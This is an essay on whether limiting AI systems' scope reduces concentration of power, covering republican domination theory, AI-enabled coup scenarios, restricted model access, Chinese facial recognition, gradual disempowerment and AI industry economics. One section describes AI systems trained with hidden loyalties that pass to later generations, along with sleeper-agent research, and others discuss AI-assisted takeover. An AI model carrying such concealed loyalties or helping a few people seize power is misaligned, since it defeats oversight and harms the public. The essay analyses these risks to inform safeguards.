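# Whether structural limits on AI system scope reduce the concentration of power

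## What it means to limit an AI system's scope

A scope limit on an AI system restricts where the system operates, how far ahead it plans, what data it takes in, or what people may use it for. Companies often set such limits for practical reasons, as when a shop wants its refund software to handle only refunds. Some writers on AI fear that it could let a few people do what now takes the cooperation of many. They propose dividing AI into confined systems so that no single system gives anyone that much power.

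A limit on an AI system's scope is structural if design, law or organisation holds it in place, whatever the intentions of whoever runs the system. However, somebody still owns the confined systems. If one owner has final authority over all of them, dividing the work among them may reduce that owner's power a great deal or hardly at all.

### Four kinds of limit

A territorial limit confines a system to a place. A robotaxi company, for instance, can program its cars to refuse trips outside one city. Governments also set territorial limits. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) discusses China's rules on keeping data inside the country and American export controls on advanced computing.

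An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Its planning horizon is how far into the future developers train it to pursue results. For example, if training rewards a grocer's stock-ordering agent only for high sales and low waste this week, the agent gets no reward for pressuring a supplier now to get lower prices next year.

The most familiar limits are on the data a system can take in. A hospital's scheduling system might read the appointment book but not the medical records. Scientific American's *Don't Regulate Artificial Intelligence* described an early society-wide version of this idea, in which consumers would give a company information for one application only, and the government would need a search warrant to obtain it.

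Limits on permitted uses restrict a system to specified tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Buddy, an agent that helps customers of the retailer Bunnings choose from its product catalogue. The European Union's AI Act also focuses on use, sorting systems into risk tiers by the context in which they are applied rather than by their capability.

Most of these limits are proposed separately. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to combining them all, omitting only a limit on the planning horizon. It proposes that machines not take in data from people without their consent, learn more than one job, act where people live unless local humans steer them, or process any data beyond what humans curate for a set purpose.

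### Harm and domination

A limit can make an AI system less harmful without reducing its owner's power, because harm is different from domination. Harm is damage that somebody actually suffers, while domination is being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

The distinction comes from republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), especially the work of Philip Pettit. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, which does not require actual interference: one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

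The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, is a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods. Republicans find that absurd. They think that to be free he needs a change in law or institutions that makes the master "less of a master", and that a kinder master is no substitute.

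Hamilton applies this to the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms. These companies can shape what users do and think, and users have few ways to hold them to account. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies it to a hypothetical superintelligent machine. He argues that if only the machine's goodwill stops it from harming people, they live as its pets, however well it treats them.

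Suppose a police chief allows officers to run face-recognition searches only for suspects in violent crimes. Residents suffer less harm because wrongful stops fall, but they remain as dominated as before because the chief can withdraw the rule with a memo. Now suppose a statute requires a judge's approval for every search. Searches slow down, some violent suspects stay free for longer, and harm may rise, but domination falls because the chief can no longer search at will.

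How much a scope limit reduces arbitrary power depends on what makes power arbitrary, and philosophers disagree about that. On one view, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. On the other, the people it affects must control it, directly or through others. A company that binds itself with a public and unbreakable scope limit could meet the first standard, but it would meet the second only if the people affected had some control over the limit.

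Some philosophers reject the whole approach. A common complaint is that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Pettit answers that a reliably benevolent master also provides that security but is still a master. In a reply to the domination argument in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Morgan Luck argues that losing freedom to a superintelligent AI need not be bad if the AI is an agent that would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. Luck may be right, but scope limits are mostly a precaution against human owners, and nobody can guarantee that those owners will be agents of that kind.

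### System, operator and owner

The police example involves the search software, the officers who run it, and the department, whose chief makes the final decisions. A limit can apply to any one of these without applying to the others.

Limits on the system alone are the easiest to write and to overrate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what AI systems may do without authorisation, but concedes that harmful users can exploit a system that has hardly any autonomy. Within its limits, an obedient system does whatever its operator wants. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that where an AI's built-in constraints coerce its users, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that defined the constraints. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the extreme case of an AI that is powerful enough to dominate humanity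 and faithfully serves the people in control of it. Reliable obedience would remove the danger of the AI turning on those people, but they could use it to take over in whatever way they liked.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, by contrast, want policymakers to treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because such systems already make consequential decisions with little human involvement. If they are right, restricting such a system does limit a power in its own right, but the owner's power still has to be dealt with.

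The two problems may also differ in how solvable they are. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets six tests for a hypothetical superintelligence that holds bounded authority over people. Scope limitation and non-domination are separate tests, and the arrangement fails both. Rost thinks better institutions could fix the first failure but not the second, because people could not effectively contest the decisions of something permanently and vastly more capable than they are. His case is far from a stock-ordering agent, but it shows that limiting a system's scope well does not guarantee that people are free from domination.

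### Law, contract and design

Laws, contracts, and technical design can all limit an AI system's scope. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes the effects that a system can produce by construction from the effects that some policy covers. Design changes what the system can do, while laws and contracts change what policy covers. Problems come from effects that a system can produce but no policy covers. There are more of these effects as developers add tools, because a language model can chain tools together in sequences that nobody foresaw.

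In practice one limit often exists in several forms. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) describes regulations that determine what information an AI system may access, process, retain and disclose, which engineers then have to build into the system. For the police department the three forms might look like this:

| Form | The limit | Who can lift it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A statute requires a judge's approval for each search | The legislature, or any official with power to grant exemptions |
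| Contract | The vendor's terms allow searches only for violent crimes | The vendor and the department, by agreement |
| Technical design | The software runs no search without a code from the court | Whoever can alter the software, or the department by buying another product |

Design is often the firmest of the three limits against an operator. In Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a firmer limit for systems that act autonomously. He wants guarantees on their scope of action, each consisting of a probability and a reason to believe it. But an owner who controls the code can rebuild the system, so design binds an owner only when someone else controls changes to it. Law can bind a company, but it binds a government only if courts or another authority can enforce it against that government.

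### Four systems, one owner

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, makes the ownership point exact. Economists compute it by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. American competition authorities generally consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024).

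If four separately owned suppliers of AI systems each hold a quarter of a market, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500, which counts as highly concentrated. A market of equal firms would need at least six to fall below that threshold (10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667). The number of firms is a poor guide to concentration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust Basics* gives the example of four firms with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, for which the index is 9,412.

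If one company owns all four systems and walls them off from one another, with separate data and tasks, the score is 10,000, because the index counts firms and there is only one. Dividing the systems doesn't divide their ownership, so a government that wants to do that needs a different tool, such as a rule that keeps a firm in one line of business out of another.

The index does not capture the protection that comes from dividing records among several administrators, though. Imagine a government that keeps tax, health, police and travel records in four systems, each with its own administrator, and a leader who wants an illegal file on an opponent drawn from all four. Suppose each administrator would comply with probability one half, independently of the others. The leader's chance of success is then (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. If the government combined the records in one system with one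 administrator, the chance would rise to one half, even though ownership would be the same.

That protection is real but easily lost. If the leader can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint a replacement with the same odds of complying, the leader eventually gets the file, after an average of four dismissals, compared with one in the combined system. Four dismissals take time and leave witnesses, so a court or a newspaper may be able to step in. If the leader has picked all four administrators for loyalty, the calculation no longer applies. And if AI agents do the administrators' work, there may be nobody to refuse.

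### The older idea and its price

The idea that dividing power protects people is much older than computers. James Madison's *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 in defence of the proposed American constitution, described a "double security" in which the people's power is divided first between two distinct governments, federal and state, and then among separate departments within each. The framers knew that this would make government slower. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1926 dissent that the separation of powers was adopted "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power".

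The analogy with AI holds only up to a point. In *Federalist 51*, Madison wanted the branches of the legislature to be elected in different ways and to be "as little connected with each other" as their common work allowed. Senators, for example, do not owe their seats to the House. But four AI systems that answer to one owner are closely connected through that owner, even if their databases are separate.

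Republican theorists also think power can be divided too much. *A republican dispersion of powers* (Pettit, 2020) defends spreading power by separating it, sharing it and outsourcing some of it to independent agencies, but prefers Australia's moderate version to the American one. Pettit argues that when many people can block a law, the results are gridlock, sprawling bills that nobody has checked for coherence, and backroom deals. Lobbyists also find it easier to influence a few marginal legislators than a whole governing party. Heavy division can therefore shift power to whoever is good at winning over the people who each hold a part of it.

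The first standard objection to limiting AI systems is capability loss, meaning that a limited system can no longer do some tasks, or does them worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that locking down an agent's scope makes it more controllable but far less general-purpose, which suits claims processing and similar routine work. The objection is harder to answer if, as a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Bounded AI might be viable* suspects, nobody yet knows how to build a system that reasons very well in one narrow domain without also being able to reason well in general. In that case, many "narrow" products will be general systems with restrictions on their use, and their owners will keep the general capability.

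The second objection is that making divided systems work together takes time and money and introduces errors. The hospital scheduler that cannot read medical records may book an MRI scan for a patient with an unsafe metal implant, so staff have to check every booking. People face burdens like these every day, while the abuse that the limit guards against may never happen, so they will ask for exceptions. Rost expects the pressure for exceptions to be unrelenting where a system outperforms every human institution.

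### What to ask of any scope limit

Four questions help in judging a limit on an AI system's scope. The first is who can lift it. If the owner can do so alone, the limit may still prevent accidents, but it does little about domination. The second is whether the limit held once someone powerful wanted it gone, which is still unknown if nobody has ever challenged it. The third is how much capability was lost, how much extra coordination was needed, and who bore those burdens. The fourth is whether power shrank or moved to whoever owns the pieces, puts them together or grants the exemptions. Answering that requires counting the separate owners before and after, as well as the people whose refusal could still stop an abuse.

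## How AI could let a few people take political power

Every ruler so far has needed many people to obey orders, so it matters how many could still refuse. A president who wants to shut down the legislature needs soldiers to stand at the doors, officials to keep paying the soldiers, and workers to keep the power stations running. Any of these people can refuse. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. It argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

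If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a leader no longer has to win those people over. Large projects have always depended on many people, each of whom needed some reason to think the work was acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI workforce needs only training and electricity, so whoever decides what it obeys could use it as an army without persuading any soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience would also do less to undo a coup, since the new ruler could run the country without the strikers.

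All of this depends on how capable AI becomes. Forethought envisions systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers, but it does not assume that the whole army is automated. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

### AI that obeys one leader

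Forethought describes three mechanisms, the simplest of which is that AI systems openly obey one person. This can start without a plot to seize power. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a hostile neighbour buys robots in a hurry, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Years later, he gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

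Training robot soldiers to put the law first is hard because the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. A robot that refuses orders that may be illegal would also be less effective in an ordinary war, so generals will object to buying it.

Forethought mainly proposes dividing command. Small groups of autonomous weapons could report to different junior officers, so that a general who wanted to use a large force would have to command it through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups could act together only when several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Forethought also wants armies to buy from several providers and to fit weapons with an off-switch that works even if the AI does not behave as intended.

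The advice on providers matters more for AI than for people. Suppose four copies of one AI model replaced the four administrators in the earlier example of the illegal file. Given the same request, they would probably all comply or all refuse, so the leader's chance of success would rise from one in sixteen back to about one half. Using models from four unrelated developers would restore some of the independence.

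More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. They could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and rogue AI systems, while human soldiers dealt with any domestic uprising. This rule limits the weapons' scope by both territory and use, and it bears directly on the risk of a few people seizing power. However, somebody could change the software, or a leader could exploit the definitions by calling protesters foreign agents and invoking the exception for invaders.

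The other two kinds of limit would help much less here. Without access to tax or address records, the robots would be slower to find opposition politicians, but they could still surround the parliament. Limiting how far ahead the robots can plan would barely matter, because the leader does the planning and the robots only have to carry out immediate orders.

### AI with a hidden loyalty

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. In its scenario, the executive first replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the following one with the same hidden loyalty, and the armed forces eventually buy later systems that still have it.

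Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought thought such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that secretly adding it to a prominent model would take so much technical work that someone would notice. It worries that fewer people will be around to notice as AI takes over the work of building AI.

Use restrictions are a weak defence against a system that somebody has trained to only appear obedient. They may help more during development, if companies train their research systems to refuse to insert hidden loyalties and keep logs of who asked. Confining each system to one region or agency would limit the damage from a single subverted system, but only if the systems come from different developers. Forethought points out that several arms manufacturers might all design their weapons with AI from the same company,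 which could then subvert all of them. A defence ministry therefore has to count how many AI developers its suppliers rely on, as well as how many suppliers it has.

Limits on access to data can make an AI system's hidden loyalty harder to find. Auditors need the model's internals, its training data and preferably the history of the code that produced it, and a company that keeps these separate for security also keeps them from the auditors. Training a system to plan over short periods might make it worse at pursuing a concealed plan for months, but it would not stop a person who knows how to trigger the loyalty from waiting for the right moment.

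Dividing control among people is more promising. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all of the work, and that several people review every piece of code. It concedes that these measures can slow the work, which gives an executive seeking power a legitimate-sounding reason to drop them.

### Exclusive access and Claude Mythos Preview

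In the third mechanism, a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it to hack the army's systems, design weapons in secret or out-plan their opponents. This doesn't require disloyal AI systems inside the government. The gap could open between companies, as rising costs leave fewer of them at the frontier. It could also open within a company if an executive demanded a version without safeguards or monitoring, on the grounds that it saves time, while employees and the public got a weaker one.

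Safety measures can also give a few organizations access to AI that others lack. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to release its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it instead gave access to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's reason was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

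The safety case was strong. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Attackers with the same model could have found many of these flaws first, and Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards good enough to prevent that. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

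Yet Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools of this kind. Its two hundred partners were at most one in a thousand of these. The rest had to hope that somebody with access would protect the software they used. A private company chose the partners, and a hospital that it left out had no right of appeal. In republican terms, the hospital depended on a master, even though nothing suggests that Anthropic has so far chosen badly.

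Forethought had recommended something close to this arrangement a year earlier. It wanted those who secure critical systems to get powerful hacking abilities first, with several parties watching in case someone exploited flaws instead of fixing them. It strongly opposes giving a dangerous capability to only one actor, because that makes a coup much easier. Sharing it among several trusted institutions lowers that risk without giving terrorists access. By that measure, two hundred partners are far better than one. The partners' advantage over everyone else was also partly temporary, because on June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

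Three days later the US government showed that it could decide access too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and cited national security without giving specific details. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply it had to switch both models off for all customers. Everyone therefore lost access, with at most a few hours' notice. By November, Anthropic was offering the public a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

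Limits on territory and use can keep a dangerous ability from criminals, but they widen the developer's lead when they bind only its customers. Keeping customers' records apart does not limit a model's hacking ability. A limit on planning horizon could also bind the developer, because developers set it in training. If a company trained only short-horizon models, its executives would have the same limited system as everyone else. Forethought similarly suggests that companies could avoid training a version without safeguards. An executive who controls training could still order an unrestricted model later, so someone else would have to monitor the training.

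### A president with an artificial civil service

These scenarios mostly concern future AI. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that tools available now, or within a few years, could greatly strengthen an American president who stays within existing law. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, was struck there by how hard the federal government is to govern. Offices keep information to themselves, decisions are made in many places, and career officials have enormous autonomy, mainly because nobody can supervise nearly three million people.

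He describes four ways AI could extend what presidents do. AI-enabled attacks could give presidents a continuing reason to use emergency powers, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every rule against everyone. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would punish people more harshly than Congress intended. The government could drown out critics with personalised messages, since the constitutional protection of free speech does not restrict the government's own speech. In national security, secrecy would prevent outsiders from examining AI decisions that nobody can explain, and some operations would be finished before Congress heard of them.

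The fifth way is to use AI to control the government itself. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule. A president has time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 issues. The model would predict the president's view on others, such as wetlands permits and organic labelling, and flag any official whose work departed from it. This would put into practice the unitary executive theory, the view that the constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's personal control.

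Much of the lecture is hypothetical. Its nearest real example is from early 2025, when the new administration's Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Sorting replies is very different from testing loyalty, though officials could try to use the same software for both. The example still exposes a gap in use restrictions, because Llama is an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, so Meta had no practical way to stop the department from using it.

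Keeping data in separate stores is the limit that matters most here, because universal enforcement and close supervision both require combining records that different offices hold. It would also make propaganda less personalized, but would not reduce the amount of it. A territorial limit would not protect Americans from their own government. A short planning horizon would not protect them either, since an AI system can check a memo against the president's views in seconds.

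It is harder to say who would impose such limits. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its own approval before the executive deploys powerful AI, but a president can veto that law, interpret it narrowly or use classification to hide the system. He also doubts that keeping a human in the loop would help much if that person just approves the system's decisions without scrutiny.

There are also reasonable arguments for using AI to carry out government policy. Rozenshtein thinks it could make public services faster and less biased, and automated enforcement might treat people more equally than officials do. Voters who elect a president also have some claim to see the president's policies carried out. Civil servants can quietly obstruct popular orders as well as illegal ones, and keeping government divided means accepting some of that obstruction.

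### Facial recognition and protest in China

China is the best place to look for measured effects of AI on political control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the authorities suppress unrest, and whether suppressing unrest helps the companies that sell the technology. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. The database included 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and public security agencies, such as the police.

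Police bought more of the technology after unrest increased. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher, which is a modest but clear effect. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. The estimate compares quarters within the same prefecture and allows for national trends.

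Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To account for this, the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. On a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a particular place changes the odds that people there will protest, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Unrest predicted from the weather was followed by a larger rise in purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

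It was harder to establish whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Changes in the weather again provided a way to test this. Weather that normally brings more unrest brought less of it in prefectures that had already built up a large stock of police AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result is less likely to be explained by those prefectures being richer or more modern.

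Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, real example of the process that worries Forethought, since it leaves fewer officers on the street who might hesitate. The companies selling the technology also gained. Two years after a first contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. Firms with such contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting.

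Beraja and colleagues' evidence is about an existing government getting stronger, which is different from a small group seizing power. China's ruling party was firmly in control before it began using AI, and the researchers do not claim that the country's stability rests mainly on AI.

The study nevertheless gives reason not to rely heavily on territorial limits. Its main analysis excludes contracts with the central and provincial governments, so the buyers were hundreds of separate local authorities. Control still grew, because all of them answered to one party. Local buyers also didn't always order local systems. One city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

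A rule against reusing police data might weaken the commercial half of the cycle, since access to that data is one of the benefits the researchers think contractors receive. A ban on using facial recognition against protesters would address the problem directly, but the government would have to impose it on itself. Limiting the planning horizon would do nothing, because matching a face to a name doesn't require planning.

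### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose political power without anyone taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. States educate their citizens and give them rights in part because they need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.

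If AI did most of the work, companies that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. Tax revenue would come increasingly from AI profits. The paper compares this with states that live on oil, where rulers can pay off important supporters and need little from everyone else. Elections may continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and the government would lose less by ignoring voters.

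The obvious remedies can create a different imbalance of power. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people have an income again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, less autonomy for AI in particular fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit gives up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the harder companies will try to get around the rule. Countries that adopt such limits may also fall behind countries that don't, so the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. Territorial limits are especially vulnerable to this because they don't apply to the rest of the world.

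Scope limits face a further difficulty, because the paper argues that this drift could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its instructions required. A tax office could replace its clerks with fifty narrow systems, each with its own data, a horizon of one day and a short list of permitted tasks. The clerks would lose their jobs just as they would if one general system replaced them. Only a rule that reserved some of the work for people would prevent this, and employers would press hardest to relax that kind of rule.

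The argument depends heavily on the idea that states look after people because they need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive at least some loss of that need (although Norway still taxes its citizens heavily). Delegation also need not mean permanent defeat, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The stopgaps would be worth having if they kept those options open for long enough.

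### When concentration becomes extreme

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme: AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot, but it falls far short of this definition.

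Project Glasswing does not come close to meeting that standard. Facial recognition in China helps a government that most people there cannot vote out, but AI did not put that government in power. Even a successful coup in one large country might not meet the standard. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one percent, so a new dictator would still face powerful rivals.

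This definition differs from the republican idea of domination in its second condition, because Stead and Hobbs think concentrated power does harm only when somebody exercises it. A government that took their view might wait for signs of abuse before imposing limits. By then, if the third condition is right, it could be too late to impose them.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but it also presents reasons for scepticism. AI may turn out less powerful than people fear, or rivals may quickly catch up with whoever leads. Voters, courts, the press and most of today's powerful people would have strong reasons to resist a takeover. Would-be dictators may also hesitate to trust an AI army that could turn on them. Anthony Aguirre goes further and expects a superintelligent AI to take power for itself instead of giving it to its owner.

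Some concentration might make the world safer. A single AI developer would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no competitors to race against. If only one actor had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it than if it were widely available. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce these dangers without putting one group in charge, and that a race to become that group would itself be dangerous. It leaves open whether concentration would increase or reduce other risks overall.

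Sceptics can also point out that limiting one actor's power may increase another's. Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but it may make it easier for the officials in charge of that oversight. Forethought proposes involving the legislature, the courts, independent auditors and several competing developers, so that no single overseer has the final say. It admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but hopes that most people who might seize power are opportunists who would not try unless they were presented with an easy chance.

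## Concentration in the AI industry and proposals to separate its layers

Many safeguards against an AI-enabled coup require more than one AI developer. An army cannot buy from rival suppliers if only one exists, and competitors cannot catch up with the leading company without chips to train on. The structure of the AI industry therefore affects political power as well as prices.

According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI makes it easier to start a company but also gives large companies advantages that strengthen their hold on a market. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman expect a few companies to dominate the industry unless governments intervene. Their main remedies limit the scope of companies, not of AI systems. One would forbid a firm that controls essential infrastructure from competing with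 the customers who depend on it.

### Why AI favours large companies

The economist Maximilian Kasy treats the training of an AI model like any other kind of production. The inputs are data, computing power, expertise and energy, and the output is the model's performance. Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, quotes an equation that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

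L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the amount of text it trains on. A and B are constants. L₀ is the error that would remain at any scale, because language is partly unpredictable.

Both inputs have diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters shrinks the first term by about 21 percent. Halving that term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about twelve times as much text. In many industries, diminishing returns help small firms survive, but AI companies took equations like this one as evidence that spending more would reliably buy a better model and that clever design alone would not win the market. Kasy argues that the resulting race for scale shut out universities and other non-commercial developers.

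The race can pay off because a company trains a model once and then sells it to any number of customers. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 100 million has to recover only $10. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a company can spread the cost across industries as well as customers.

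Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market, fewer companies can cover it, and the industry moves towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market for AI is growing quickly too, and in 2024 they thought it unclear whether the market or the cost would grow faster.

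Spending has since reached a level few companies can match. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Most AI start-ups rent computing power from companies like these instead of building their own data centres.

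Feedback from users could widen a leader's advantage. A popular chatbot collects more ratings and conversations, which its owner can use to train a better chatbot that attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop, whose strength depends on how much use improves the chatbot and how quickly the data loses its value. In this model, if the loop is strong enough, the industry tends towards natural monopoly even if no company behaves unfairly. Korinek and Vipra are more cautious because they think user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that lagging firms can have the advantage if extra data soon stops helping much.

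They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. Their evidence in 2024 was that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If this loop were already decisive, one lab should be increasing its lead over the rest.

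### Models, chips and clouds

So far, no lab has kept a large lead in model quality. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 percent of the market for generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which also ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent. Less than a year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Based on users' ratings, the top-ranked model had only a 55 percent chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

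Competition remained close in late 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all near the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed ones.

Chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated. Wells Fargo estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and have invested in the developers that rent from them. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while also building competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

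A large market share does not prove that a company can exploit its customers. A study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), draws on Carl Shapiro's argument that efficient firms may simply win more business, and that a broad market figure can mislead. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, also depends on which companies count as separate firms. OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 shares add 2,421 points to the index if the companies are counted separately, and 4,761 if they are counted as one.

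### Moving local knowledge to the centre

AI could also help companies grow larger in other industries. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because much of the necessary knowledge belongs to people on the spot and is hard to put into words. A café manager, for instance, knows what the neighbours like to eat and when the commuters arrive.

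Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case for leaving decisions to local people. AI can turn what the manager knows into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters process far more data than any human could.

Their model begins with two local managers and a headquarters, and asks who should own the local businesses. Contracts cannot cover everything, so people put in effort according to how strong their position will be when they later divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if negotiations with headquarters fail, which gives her more reason to learn local tastes. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, the model favours letting her own the café. If AI can transfer it to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

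λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how much coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value a manager can produce without headquarters. If coordination raises the value by half (λ = 1.5) and managers can produce a tenth of it alone (α = 0.1), the threshold is 1.3 and headquarters should own the cafés. If managers can produce half of it alone (α = 0.5), the threshold rises to 2.5 and the condition no longer determines who should own them.

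A second version has N similar businesses, of which headquarters can keep track of only K. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés, a head office that can follow five of them and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 2.24. If AI lets the office follow all ten, the threshold falls to 1.12. A chain with λ = 1.5 would then meet the condition, even though coordination would be no more valuable than before.

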